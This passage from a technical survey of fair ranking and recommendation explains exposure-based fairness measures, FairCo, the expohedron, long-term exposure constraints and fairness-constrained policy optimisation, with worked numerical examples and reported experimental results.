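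A site could keep one account per host by adding up the scores of all the host's listings. Biega and colleagues point out that this would give larger organisations more exposure, and they leave it to policymakers to decide whether that is fair. Combined accounts would stop hosts from erasing a surplus of attention, but a duplicate listing would still increase the attention a host is due unless the site detected the duplicate.

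The method also never resets its totals, which run from the first ranking onwards. By contrast, *The Attention Market* (2026), which presents a newer method of re-ranking lists as they come in, describes exposure that builds up over a period such as one day.

### Equal ratios, unequal benefits

The definition constrains the total attention each host receives, but not which rankings it comes from. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) describes a job site that shows mostly men for well-paid jobs and mostly women for badly paid ones. Exposure can be proportional to relevance while the women earn less from it. Similarly, a host could get all of their attention in the quiet season. Some exposure also loses value as time passes.

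Saito and Joachims also show that an item can do worse under proportional exposure than under a random order. Their example has two users and two items, and each user looks only at the top-ranked item. An item's benefit is the expected number of interested users who see it, so showing it first to a user for whom its relevance is 0.8 adds 0.8 to its benefit.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to user 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
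| Relevance to user 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total relevance | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Benefit with proportional exposure | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Benefit with random order | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Benefit under Saito and Joachims' rule | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Proportionality gives item 1 an exposure of 1.3 and item 2 an exposure of 0.7. The most useful arrangement shows item 1 to user 1 every time and item 2 to user 2 70% of the time. Item 2 then gets 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, less than the 0.35 it would get if the site tossed a coin for each user.

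Their alternative is to maximise the product of all the items' benefits. The product is zero if any item's benefit is zero, so this rule gives every item some benefit whenever possible. Here it shows item 1 to user 1 and item 2 to user 2. The combined benefit is 1.20, compared with 1.23 under proportional exposure and 1.30 when item 1 is always first.

They then simulated 100 users and 50 items. When users' tastes were most concentrated on popular items, 40% of items got over 10% less benefit from proportional exposure than from a random order. No item lost that much under the product rule, but users got less relevant recommendations than under proportional exposure.

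The product rule also has a weakness. In the small example it gives both items equal exposure, although item 1 has nearly twice the total relevance, and item 1's provider might reasonably call that unfair. But Saito and Joachims' criticism of proportionality itself is hard to answer. They ask why exposure should be proportional to merit rather than, say, merit squared, and find that nobody has justified either choice. A flat rated 80 out of 100 deserves 80% as much attention as a perfect one if exposure is proportional to merit, but 64% if it is proportional to merit squared. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) replaces exposure with providers' income, but still assumes that the total should be proportional to relevance.

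### Whether relevance measures what a listing deserves

Biega and colleagues assume that the system's relevance scores are proportional to true relevance, and that relevance is a good stand-in for what a listing deserves. They consider review ratings a reasonable substitute on Airbnb, though they note that ratings tend to cluster at the high end. They also allow other ways of converting ratings into merit. A flat with 4.8 stars deserves 7% more attention than one with 4.5 if merit is proportional to the full rating, but 60% more if only the part above four stars counts.

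If a platform suspects its relevance scores are biased and can't correct them, Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention. This is the same method with all the relevance scores set equal. It removes the bias in the scores, along with any real information they contain.

Biega later helped to test the assumption. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, simulated a search system that learns relevance from users' clicks and corrects for position bias. They used two artificial datasets and one of Wikipedia articles, each with 50,000 items whose true relevance they knew or assumed, and set five criteria for the learned scores:

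| Criterion | Question | Result on all three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Do more relevant items tend to get higher scores? | Met |
| Consistency | Do the scores settle down as training continues? | Met |
| Stability | Do repeated runs give similar scores? | Met |
| Comparability | Do the scores preserve the proportions between items? | Not met for individual items |
| Availability | Do all items have scores distributed like their true relevance? | Not met |

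Comparability matters most here because proportional attention depends on the ratios between scores. The rank correlations between true and learned relevance were 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27, all below the study's threshold of 0.3. The failure on availability is less worrying because it arose at least partly from the true scores having only a few grades, while the learned scores could take any value.

The effect on measured fairness was often small. On one artificial dataset, the amortised measure was 19.95 with learned scores and 19.52 with true ones, and on the other the two results were almost identical. The direction of the error also varied, and for some mixes of group sizes a system looked fairer with learned scores than with true ones, so a site that has only learned scores cannot tell whether its measurement overstates or understates fairness.

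### Searches that do people harm

The 2018 definition adds up attention from every search as if all attention were welcome. Suppose two dentists are equally relevant to the searches "best dentist" and "rude dentist", and only the top result gets any attention. The site puts one dentist on top for "best dentist" and the other on top for "rude dentist". Each receives one unit of attention and deserves one, so the measured unfairness is zero.

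*What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this fairwashing, because the rankings look fairer than they are. *UNFair* (De Jonge and Hiemstra, 2023) had already shown that search engine results can be manipulated in ways that amortised measures don't detect.

The 2025 remedy gives each search a polarity, such as +1 for "best dentist" and −1 for "rude dentist", and multiplies both attention and relevance by it before adding them up. The first dentist's attention now totals +1 and the second's −1, while each deserves 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the measured unfairness rises from 0 to 2.

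Balagopalan and colleagues tested such weights on 57 candidate searches from the hiring site Xing. They imagined a recruiter looking for software engineers, gave the four software searches a weight of 1 and the rest 0, and assumed that men and women were equally relevant. The weights raised unfairness by 16% on the amortised measure and about sixteenfold on a measure that compares groups' ratios of exposure to relevance. On a third measure, which averages over all searches, unfairness fell by 90%, probably because 53 of the 57 searches now counted as zero.

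The results therefore depend on who sets the weights and which measure they use. For their other datasets, Balagopalan and colleagues labelled searches about doctors by hand and labelled Wikipedia topics with a sentiment model. A person can easily judge "rude dentist", but it's less clear what a positive or negative topic would mean for the articles listed under it.

Positive and negative amounts can also cancel out in a weighted total. A dentist who ranks first for both "best dentist" and "rude dentist" ends with a total of zero, the same as a dentist who appears in neither search.

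A single weight per search also assumes that attention has the same value for everyone in the list. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where this assumption fails, in which automated agents start conversations with people on a dating platform. In a survey of 2,499 users, women were less willing than men to talk to another person's agent. If agents contacted 10% of women and 10% of men, women would get 1.69 times as much unwanted contact per person. To equalise unwanted contact, agents would have to contact women at 70% of the rate for men. A platform generally can't equalise both contact rates and unwanted contact, so it would have to choose between them.

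### The largest gap instead of the sum

*What's in a Query* makes two further changes to the 2018 measure. Balagopalan and colleagues minimise the largest individual gap between attention and relevance instead of the sum of the gaps, because a sum of 10 can mean that ten hosts are each off by 1 or that two are each off by 5. They also compare how attention and relevance are spread over the searches, in addition to comparing the totals.

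They tested the new method, DistFaiR, against the 2018 one on two artificial datasets, about 13,500 Wikipedia articles, and 6,197 doctors' profiles from the review site RateMDs. For the doctors, a language model scored how well patients' reviews matched searches such as "short wait time". The table shows results for the version of DistFaiR that compares totals. Both methods had to keep at least 80% of ranking quality.

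| Data | Cut in largest gap: 2018 method | Cut in largest gap: DistFaiR | Cut in sum of gaps: 2018 method | Cut in sum of gaps: DistFaiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, two relevance levels | 82.5% | 82.5% | 68.9% | 58.3% |
| Artificial, continuous relevance | 61.4% | 62.0% | 45.4% | 28.0% |
| Wikipedia articles | 68.8% | 68.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Doctors | 28.3% | 69.8% | 5.7% | −0.4% |

Each method did best, or tied for best, on the quantity it was designed to reduce. Only for the doctors did the new method have a clear advantage on the largest gap, and there it kept 85% of ranking quality while the older method kept 89%. The sum of the doctors' gaps became slightly worse, so helping the doctor with the largest gap left the others no better off overall.

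The results for groups were mixed as well. Biega and colleagues had pointed out that if every individual's attention matches their relevance, every group's does too. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that when gaps remain, no group's gap can exceed the largest individual gap, under suitable measures. A group's gap can still grow within that limit. For the doctors, the largest group gap fell by 62% with DistFaiR and rose by 8% with the 2018 method. On the artificial data with continuous relevance, it rose by 36% with DistFaiR and fell by 39% with the 2018 method.

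Comparing the spread of attention can even make taking turns look less fair than a fixed order. One of the 2025 measures sorts a listing's attention values and its relevance values from lowest to highest, then averages the differences between the two lists. In the earlier example, A deserves 0.52 every time. If A is always on top, its attention is always 0.6, and the average difference is 0.08. In the cycle A, B, A, B, A, its attention is 0.6 three times and 0.4 twice, and the average difference is 0.096. The averages for B are the same. The fixed order therefore counts as fairer because its average difference is lower, although B's total attention falls further short of what it deserves with every ranking.

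## Correcting unfairness while the system is still learning: news and films

Biega and colleagues balanced attention against relevance scores that the site already had. A news site has no such scores for new articles. It has to use clicks to learn what people want to read, and the clicks depend partly on where it placed each article. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) presents FairCo, a ranking method that corrects disparities while it is still estimating merit.

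### Two faults in a simple news ranking

Morik and colleagues start with a site that has 20 new articles each day. It shows them to the first reader in random order, then sorts them by how often people have read them so far. If the first reader opens the article in third place, that article moves to the top, where the feedback loop tends to keep it. Even with unlimited readers, the counts would not measure how many people wanted each article.

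This ranking would be unfair even if the system knew exactly what readers wanted because, as with Singh and Joachims' job applicants, a small difference in relevance can produce a large difference in exposure. If 51% of readers want the ten right-leaning articles and 49% want the ten left-leaning ones, sorting by popularity gives the right-leaning articles 65% of the exposure under the usual position weights.

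Morik and colleagues warn that left-leaning readers might then leave the site. FairCo would not undo that loss, because it defines an article's merit as the share of the site's current users who want it. Once left-leaning readers have gone, left-leaning articles merit less exposure.

### Correcting clicks for position

In the model behind FairCo, a reader clicks on an article only after looking at it and only if it is relevant. If the site knows how likely readers are to look at each place, it can divide every click by that probability:

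estimated relevance = (1/τ) Σ *c*ₜ/*p*ₜ

Here τ is the number of users so far, *c*ₜ is 1 if user *t* clicked on the article and 0 otherwise, and *p*ₜ is the probability that user *t* looked at the place where the article appeared.

Suppose half of all readers want an article. In first place, where everyone looks, 100 readers produce about 50 clicks. In tenth place, where 29% look, they produce 14 or 15. Each click there counts as about 3.5, which brings the total back to roughly 50.

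The estimate is right on average whatever order the site used in the past, as long as every article had some chance of being seen. Morik and colleagues suggest promoting low-ranked items at random now and then if readers never scroll far enough to see them. The estimate can still be far off early on, because one lucky click on a low-ranked article changes it a lot. The correction also depends on knowing how likely readers are to look at each position. If only 20% of readers look at tenth place and the site assumes 29%, it will estimate the relevance of an article there at about 35% when it is really 50%.

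For personalised lists, FairCo uses a neural network that predicts each user's interests. Its training makes the same correction for position.

### Exposure-based and impact-based disparity

FairCo works with groups of items, such as the articles of one publisher, though a group can also be a single item. The exposure-based disparity between groups *i* and *j* is

(average exposure of *i* / merit of *i*) − (average exposure of *j* / merit of *j*)

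The average covers all the items in the group and all the rankings so far, so this is a form of amortised fairness. The impact-based disparity replaces exposure with what users did, such as clicks or purchases. With more than two groups, overall unfairness is the average size of the disparity across all pairs of groups.

The two versions can require very different rankings. Suppose everyone sees the same list, and the articles in one group have a relevance of 0.6 while those in another have 0.3. If exposure is proportional to merit, the more relevant group gets twice the exposure. Readers who see its articles are also twice as likely to click, so it gets four times the clicks. If clicks are proportional to merit, the more relevant group gets only twice the clicks, so both groups need equal exposure. Morik and colleagues found in their film experiment that reducing the impact-based disparity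 could even increase the exposure-based one.

### The error term and the gain

FairCo sorts items by an adjusted score:

score = estimated relevance + λ × error

The error is an item's accumulated shortfall. FairCo takes the disparity between the item's group and the group that has received the most relative to its merit, then multiplies it by the number of past rankings to turn an average into a total. Items in the best-served group have an error of zero. The gain, λ, sets how strongly the error raises an item's score. Engineers call this proportional control because the correction grows in proportion to the error.

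Suppose article A has a relevance of 0.6 and article B has 0.5, and that all readers look at the first place but only half look at the second. For simplicity, the site already knows these values and uses a gain of 0.1. A is always better served than B, so its score stays at 0.60.

| Round | B's shortfall before | B's score | First place | B's shortfall after | Average disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
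| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | A | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | A | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.63 | B | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.52 | A | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.58 | A | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.65 | B | 0.33 | 0.06 |

In round 1, A receives 1/0.6 = 1.67 units of exposure per unit of merit and B receives 0.5/0.5 = 1, so B falls 0.67 behind. By round 3, B's bonus is large enough to lift it above A. After six rounds, A has 5 units of exposure and B has 4, a ratio of 1.25, which is close to the 1.2 ratio of their merits.

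With a gain of 1, B would take first place in round 2 and end that round 0.5 ahead. With a gain of 0.01, A would hold first place for at least 15 rounds. Morik and colleagues likewise say that a high gain can make the ranking swing back and forth, while a low one corrects smoothly but slowly. They found that 0.01 worked well in all their experiments.

### What the convergence proof guarantees

Morik and colleagues prove that FairCo drives the average exposure-based disparity to zero at a rate proportional to 1/τ, however unfair the past has been. Relevance lies between 0 and 1, so once a group's accumulated shortfall exceeds 1/λ, its bonus exceeds 1 and all its items rank above those of the group it trails. The shortfall then can't grow. If the shortfall is below 1/λ, a single ranking can add only a limited amount to it. The total shortfall is therefore bounded, and dividing it by a growing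 number of rankings brings the average towards zero.

The proof requires merits that are positive and no longer changing. It also requires that ranking one group entirely above another gives the upper group at least as much exposure per unit of merit. The second condition fails when the lower group still gets too much exposure for its merit. If A's relevance were 0.9 and B's 0.2, B would get more exposure per unit of merit even in second place (0.5/0.2 = 2.5, against A's 1.11), so no order could make the two equal. The proof covers only the exposure-based version, although Morik and colleagues expect similar proofs to work for others.

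The guarantee is weak over short periods. With a gain of 0.01, the limit on the total disparity is a little over 100, even if no group starts out behind. The limit on the average disparity is therefore about 0.1 after 1,000 rankings and about 0.01 after 10,000. A group can also stay behind in total forever while the average shrinks, as B does in the table.

### The news and film experiments

For the news experiment, Morik and colleagues drew 30 articles at a time from a collection by Ad Fontes Media, which rates how far each article leans left or right. They simulated readers who differed in political leaning and in openness to other views. The two groups were left-leaning and right-leaning articles, and every reader saw the same list.

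The film experiment used ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. It covered 10,000 users and 100 films, grouped by studio (MGM, Warner Bros, Paramount, 20th Century Fox and Columbia). Standard software filled in the missing ratings. A neural network personalised the lists, training first after 100 users and again after every ten more.

Morik and colleagues reported most results as graphs. In *Maximizing Marginal Fairness for Dynamic Learning to Rank*, Yang and Ai (2021) repeated both experiments and gave exposure-based numbers after 6,000 simulated users. Quality is discounted cumulative gain divided by its highest possible value, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

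| Method | News: unfairness | News: quality | Films: unfairness | Films: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by raw clicks | 0.174 | 0.697 | 0.265 | 0.761 |
| Sort by corrected clicks, same list for everyone | 0.136 | 0.708 | 0.243 | 0.775 |
| Personalised lists from corrected clicks | – | – | 0.232 | 0.871 |
| Linear program | 0.010 | 0.694 | – | – |
| FairCo | 0.015 | 0.705 | 0.021 | 0.850 |

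Correcting the clicks improved quality but removed only about a fifth of the unfairness on the news data, so most of the unfairness came from sorting by relevance. Compared with the best ranking that ignored fairness, FairCo cut unfairness by 89% for news and 91% for films, and lowered quality by 0.4% and 2.4%, respectively.

The linear program, which adapts Singh and Joachims' table of probabilities, was slightly fairer than FairCo on the news data but ranked less well. It also has about *n*² variables for each user, where *n* is the number of items. Yang and Ai left it out of the film experiment because of the computation required.

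Morik and colleagues also gave the right-leaning articles a head start. The first readers were all right-leaning, followed by an equal number of left-leaning readers and then a balanced mix. After 3,000 readers, the early imbalance still affected sorting by raw clicks the most, and only FairCo had low unfairness for every length of head start. FairCo's unfairness also stayed low when the researchers changed the number of left-leaning articles or the share of left-leaning readers.

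These tests used conditions that favor the click correction, because the simulated users looked at each position with exactly the probabilities that the method assumed, and their tastes never changed. The tests show that FairCo can learn and correct unfairness at the same time when its model of attention is right, but a real site would have to estimate that model too.

### Fairness in the top places

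The film figures also depend on how far down the list people are assumed to look. The weights assume that a user has a 15% chance of looking at the film in 100th place, and that the top ten places hold only about 22% of all exposure. FairCo can therefore make up a studio's shortfall mostly in places that few real viewers reach.

Yang and Ai measured unfairness again, counting only exposure in the top places. For films, the results were:

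| Method | Top 3 | Top 10 | Whole list | Quality of top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, no fairness rule | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.232 | 0.816 |
| FairCo | 0.123 | 0.234 | 0.021 | 0.791 |
| Marginal fairness | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.312 | 0.802 |

In the top ten, FairCo was more than five times as unfair as the ranking with no fairness rule at all.

Yang and Ai's alternative fills the list from the top, one place at a time. Marginal fairness is the reduction in unfairness from adding one more item to the list. With probability λ, the program adds the most relevant remaining item from the group with the least exposure relative to merit. Otherwise it adds the most relevant remaining item from any group. (In FairCo, λ is the gain, not a probability.) Yang and Ai set λ to 0.6 for news and 0.1 for films.

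Marginal fairness made the top of the film list much fairer, but it left the list as a whole less fair than it was without any correction. The conflict was milder on the news data. Marginal fairness reduced unfairness in the top ten to 0.007, compared with 0.049 for FairCo, while unfairness over the whole list was 0.020, compared with 0.015 for FairCo.

For a film service that shows ten titles on a screen, the top-ten figures are more useful. FairCo could be limited to the top ten by giving lower positions a weight of zero in its exposure model. But items that never reach the top ten would then get no clicks, so the site would have to promote some of them deliberately to learn their relevance.

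### Mixtures of rankings worked out in advance

A site that already knows its items' relevance can calculate a fair mixture of rankings once and then deliver it, instead of correcting itself after every ranking. In the example with A and B, exposure is exactly proportional to merit if A comes first in 7 of every 11 rankings.

*Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022) gives a fast way to do this for longer lists. It represents the exposures that one ranking gives to *n* items as a point in *n*-dimensional space. The points for all possible rankings are the corners of a solid shape, the expohedron, and every achievable average of these points lies on or inside it. The algorithm starts at the fair point and moves in the direction that improves ranking quality fastest, following the surface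 once it gets there. Its path contains every trade-off where neither fairness nor quality can improve without harming the other.

The site picks a point on the path, and a second algorithm expresses it as a mixture of at most *n* rankings, where *n* is the number of items. The older method, which splits up a table of probabilities, can need (*n* − 1)² + 1 rankings. For 100 items, that is up to 9,802 rankings instead of at most 100.

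The order in which rankings are delivered also affects fairness. A site that draws rankings at random can stay unfair for a while by chance, just as ten coin tosses give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. Kletti and colleagues instead spread each ranking as evenly as possible through the sequence, like alternating heads and tails. In their tests, this brought exposure closer to the target sooner than random draws did.

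A later paper, *Pareto-Optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Rankings with a DBN Exposure Model* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022), extends the method to users who stop when they find what they want. An item's exposure then depends on how relevant the items above it are. With the paper's test settings, the second item has a 50% chance of being seen if the first is irrelevant, but only 15% if the first is fully relevant.

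Both papers compare the mixtures with a controller that, like FairCo, adds a bonus for past shortfalls. The comparisons use search data with known relevance scores, not the news and film simulations, with 1,000 rankings delivered per query. The controller came very close to the best possible trade-offs, and when fairness was the only goal, it approached the target faster than the mixture did. The later paper suggests this is because the controller can choose any ranking at each step, while the mixture is limited to *n* rankings.

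Over a long horizon, the mixture takes less computing time than the controller. In the later paper, the controller took 0.057 seconds to deliver 1,000 rankings on one dataset and 0.080 on the other, compared with 0.002 and 0.005 for the mixture. But the mixture first needed 2.1 and 4.5 seconds of calculation per query, so it became faster overall only after about 37,000 rankings on one dataset and 61,000 on the other. With the simpler model of attention, it became faster overall after several thousand. The mixture also has a mathematical guarantee of the best trade-off, which the controller lacks.

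The guarantee holds only while relevance stays the same. Kletti and colleagues assume that the scores are correct from the start, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In the film experiment, where the network's estimates changed after every ten users, the site would have to recalculate its mixtures constantly. Each new mixture would also leave past shortfalls uncorrected unless the site adjusted the target to make up for them. *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (2024) extends the geometry from individual items to groups, also for a repeated query. A controller is the better choice for the morning's news, while a mixture suits a popular search whose results rarely change.

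### From a monthly target to a single ranking

FairCo aims for exposure in proportion to merit and has no deadline. Many real commitments have both a fixed amount and a date, such as giving local musicians 30% of all exposure next month. Brantley, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints*, turn such targets into decisions on single rankings. The system tries to maximise

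total ranking quality − φ × (shortfall from the target at the end of the period)

The number φ sets the penalty for missing the target. If φ is small, the system gives up the target whenever meeting it would reduce quality too much, so whoever sets φ decides how binding the target is. Only the final total counts, so in Alamdari and colleagues' terms this is long-term fairness with a single checkpoint on the last day.

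The system has to choose today's rankings without knowing who will visit tomorrow. Brantley and colleagues compare three controllers. The myopic controller treats every ranking as if it were the last and applies the full penalty for being behind an even schedule. The stationary controller also follows an even schedule, but increases the penalty gradually as the shortfall grows. The predictive controller uses past data to forecast how much progress the remaining time will bring, and corrects only for the shortfall expected to remain.

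Suppose a music service has promised local musicians 70,000 impressions between Monday and Sunday, and their fans mostly listen at weekends. By Friday night the musicians have had 30,000. An even schedule would have given them 50,000 by then, so the stationary controller has been promoting local music to weekday listeners who don't much want it. The predictive controller forecasts 40,000 more at the weekend, so it doesn't intervene. If the weekend brings only 25,000, the service ends 15,000 short, and by the time the error is obvious there are few listeners left to reach. A forecast that is too low causes unnecessary intervention, which makes weekday lists worse.

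The stationary controller is closely related to FairCo. When the position weights for quality and exposure are the same, it sorts items by relevance plus a bonus proportional to the shortfall. Unlike FairCo's bonus, this one depends on a fixed target instead of estimated merit, and φ limits its size. Morik and colleagues borrowed their rule from engineering. Brantley and colleagues derive their similar rule from an explicit goal, which explains why such a simple correction reduces quality so little.

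They tested the controllers on recorded data:

| Data | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec: 1,411 users and 2,062 short videos | 1.1 and 3 times the usual exposure for two small groups of videos | Stationary and predictive about equal, myopic worse |
| Television: 217 channels over 12 weeks | Twice the usual exposure for a late-night channel | Predictive best |
| Artificial: 8 items over 400 steps | Exposure for two groups, one popular early and the other late | Predictive close to a controller that knew the future |

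The forecast helped when demand followed a pattern but otherwise made little difference. The television test had only 48 time slots, so its results were noisy. In the artificial test, the forecasts came from the same data as the test, so they were almost certain to be accurate.

Brantley and colleagues also tested the effect of a bad forecast, using listening data from Last.fm, a music service. They set a target of ten times the usual exposure for two artists with different fans. One artist's fans arrived in the first half of the period and the other's in the second. When they shuffled the training data, so that the forecasts missed this pattern, the predictive controller did worse than when it was trained on data in the right order.

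All three controllers also assume that the system knows each user's interests, and Brantley and colleagues leave learning those interests to future work. A new music service would therefore make errors about both who will come and what they will like.

### Work since 2025

Like Yang and Ai's work, *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) focuses on the top places in the ranking, but it builds the correction into the training of the ranking model. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) treats ranking as a choice of how to distribute exposure, so the same training method can optimize for relevance, exposure in proportion to merit, or a distribution the operator specifies.

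FairCo remains a common point of comparison. *Beyond Exposure* adapts it and the marginal fairness method to providers' income, and reports lower income unfairness for its own method than for either. Some newer work, such as *FARE* (2026), doesn't include the comparison. *FARE* uses reinforcement learning to meet fixed exposure targets for financial content on a screen with a set number of tiles. It notes that FairCo would need only one change, replacing merit with the target, and calls the missing test its "most significant omission". It's therefore unclear whether the more complicated method does any better than FairCo's one-line bonus.

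*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* suggests improving the bonus, for example by replacing the even schedule with one based on forecasts of demand, as Brantley and colleagues did. It also separates meeting an exposure target from setting one. A fast controller can meet the target over days or weeks by adjusting each ranking, but somebody has to set it, and the effects of that decision may take months to appear.

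Its example has 210 users in three groups of 100, 100 and 10. Creator 1 appeals to both large groups, creator 2 mainly to the small one, and creator 3 to almost nobody. If every user sees only their favourite creator, creator 2 gets 5% of the exposure. Creators in the example tend to quit when their exposure is below 10%. If creator 2 quits, the best remaining option for the small group has a relevance of 0.2 instead of 0.9.

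A minimum exposure of just over 10% for every creator would keep creator 2 but would also force the system to show creator 3 to people who don't want it. Exposure in proportion to merit, which is FairCo's target, would give creator 2 about 24% and creator 3 less than 1%. The proportional rule looks better here, unless only creator 3 offers some viewpoint that the platform wants to keep.

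## Groups that change as the system runs: popular and unpopular items

A film never changes studio, so a controller such as FairCo can add up a studio's exposure over thousands of rankings. But a film can move between the popular and unpopular groups. Many services want to protect the long tail, the large number of items that few people see. If a service promotes an unpopular film, the film may become popular and no longer belong to the group that needs protection.

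### Why a fixed label fails

*Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four items. Items A and B are in the popular group, C and D are in the unpopular group, and every list must contain one item from each. D attracts more clicks than C, so the system keeps choosing D for the unpopular group's slot. D becomes popular but stays in the unpopular group, which is the protected one.

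Suppose the service shows 100 such lists a week and fills each place with the group member most likely to get a click, in the order D, A, B, C. The table compares fixed labels with labels that the service updates every week by marking the two items with the most total impressions as popular.

| Item | Impressions at the start | After six weeks, fixed labels | After six weeks, updated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
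| A | 320 | 920 | 520 |
| B | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 660 | 660 |

D is already the second most shown item after two weeks. It keeps its protected place if the labels are fixed but loses it to B if they are updated. Updating the labels spreads the new impressions over three items instead of two. C still gets none, because the rule covers only the group's total and the system can always favour another member.

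*A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the general mistake as applying today's fairness limits at a later date, when today's popular items may no longer be popular. How soon that happens depends on the service. *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets from the short-video app Kuaishou. In one, 92.9% of 10,253 videos reached their peak engagement within seven days, and in the other, 94.5% of 6,777 did. Updating the groups monthly would be too slow for most of these videos. Grouping items by lifetime impressions also reacts slowly, because last month's hit can still count as popular after viewers have lost interest.

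### Recommendation as a series of decisions

Ge and colleagues model recommendation as a Markov decision process, a standard description of a series of decisions in which each choice affects the next situation. Their version has four main parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the film recommender |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the system knows when it decides | The user's profile and the last five films they responded to positively |
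| Action | What the system does | Recommends one or more films |
| Reward | What it tries to maximise | The number of recommended films that get a positive response |
| Cost | What it has to limit | The number of recommended films from the popular group |

A policy is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process adds to an ordinary one a cost, separate from the reward, and a limit on that cost. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that keep the expected total cost within the limit. FairQCM, by contrast, used the fairness score as the reward.

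The limit starts as a ratio. In each list, the number of popular films divided by the number of long-tail films must not exceed α. Since the two numbers add up to the length of the list, *K*, this means that

popular films ≤ α/(1 + α) × *K* = α′*K*

If the popular group is the top 20% of films, equal average exposure requires a ratio of 20 to 80, so α is 0.25 and α′ is 0.2. Popular films may then take one place in five. With α′ = 0.4, they may take two places in five, which gives the average popular film about 2.7 times the exposure of the average long-tail film.

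In training, the limit applies to the expected total over a series of recommendations, with later ones weighted less, so a single list can exceed it. If all steps counted equally, ten recommendations of one film each could include four popular films on average, in any order.

One weakness is that the state includes neither the current labels nor each group's past exposure. When a film changes group, the policy can't adjust until the program retrains it. Ge and colleagues' method, Fairness Constrained Policy Optimization (FCPO), therefore has to keep learning while it runs.

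### Keeping each update within the limit

Retraining could easily push the policy over the limit, so Ge and colleagues use a method from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017). The program first runs the current policy and records the rewards and costs. It then estimates how a small change in the policy would affect total reward and total cost, using these records and two neural networks, one that predicts future reward and one that predicts future cost.

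It then looks for the change that raises reward most while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy's choices close to those of the old one. The second condition, which defines the "trust region", matters because the estimates come from the old policy's recommendations and become unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently.

If a proposed change fails either check, the program makes it smaller and tries again. Suppose the limit is 4 popular films in 10 and the current policy shows 3.8. A change that would add 0.5 fails because it gives 4.3. Half of that change also fails, at 4.05, but a quarter passes, at 3.925. If the policy is already over the limit and no change within the trust region would bring it back, the program ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost.

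The alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but the right penalty can be hard to find. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tests, which used a simulated four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 led to massive violations of the limit, while a penalty of 5 kept the robot from learning to earn any reward.

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update can exceed the limit *d*:

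expected total cost ≤ *d* + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and ε measures how much the new policy's choices could change the expected cost from any one state. The bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, setting a limit of 4 guarantees only that the cost will be at most about 10.4. If the system recommends one film at a time, showing only popular films would give a total cost of only 10, which is already within that guarantee. In practice the method does much better than its guarantee, and in the robot tests it kept costs close to the limit.

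### The MovieLens experiments

Ge and colleagues used two sets of MovieLens ratings, one with 943 users and 1,682 films and the other with 6,040 users and 3,706 films. They trained on the earlier 80% of each user's ratings and tested on the rest. The 20% of films with the most impressions formed the popular group.

They compared FCPO with three standard recommenders, versions of those recommenders that re-ranked their top 200 films with Singh and Joachims' method, and a reinforcement learner without a fairness rule. In the short-term test, the labels stayed fixed. The table gives results for lists of 20 films. Quality is measured as in the FairCo experiments, and the Gini index measures inequality between individual films.

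| Method | Smaller dataset: popular share | Quality | Gini | Larger dataset: popular share | Quality | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural recommender, no fairness rule | 100% | 0.065 | 0.988 | 100% | 0.051 | 0.994 |
| Matrix factorisation with fair re-ranking | 91.0% | 0.044 | 0.830 | 98.7% | 0.040 | 0.913 |
| FCPO, limit 100% | 85.9% | 0.093 | 0.968 | 91.7% | 0.064 | 0.993 |
| FCPO, limit 80% | 65.5% | 0.071 | 0.948 | 71.4% | 0.051 | 0.974 |
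| FCPO, limit 40% | 36.9% | 0.029 | 0.732 | 61.4% | 0.035 | 0.877 |

FCPO had the best quality on both datasets when its limit on the share of popular items in a list was 100%. That limit rules out no lists, though Ge and colleagues call it a light fairness constraint, so the gain must come from the learning method. Comparing FCPO with itself at different limits is the fairest way to measure the limit's effect on quality. Lowering the limit from 100% to 80% reduced quality by 24% on the smaller dataset and 20% on the larger one. At 40%, the losses were 69% and 45%.

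The 40% limit also failed on the larger dataset, where popular films still took 61.4% of the places. As with item C, giving the long tail more places didn't always mean a better balance between individual films, because most long-tail films could still be left out. On the smaller dataset, FCPO with an 80% limit gave popular films a much lower share than the re-ranking method did, but its Gini index was higher.

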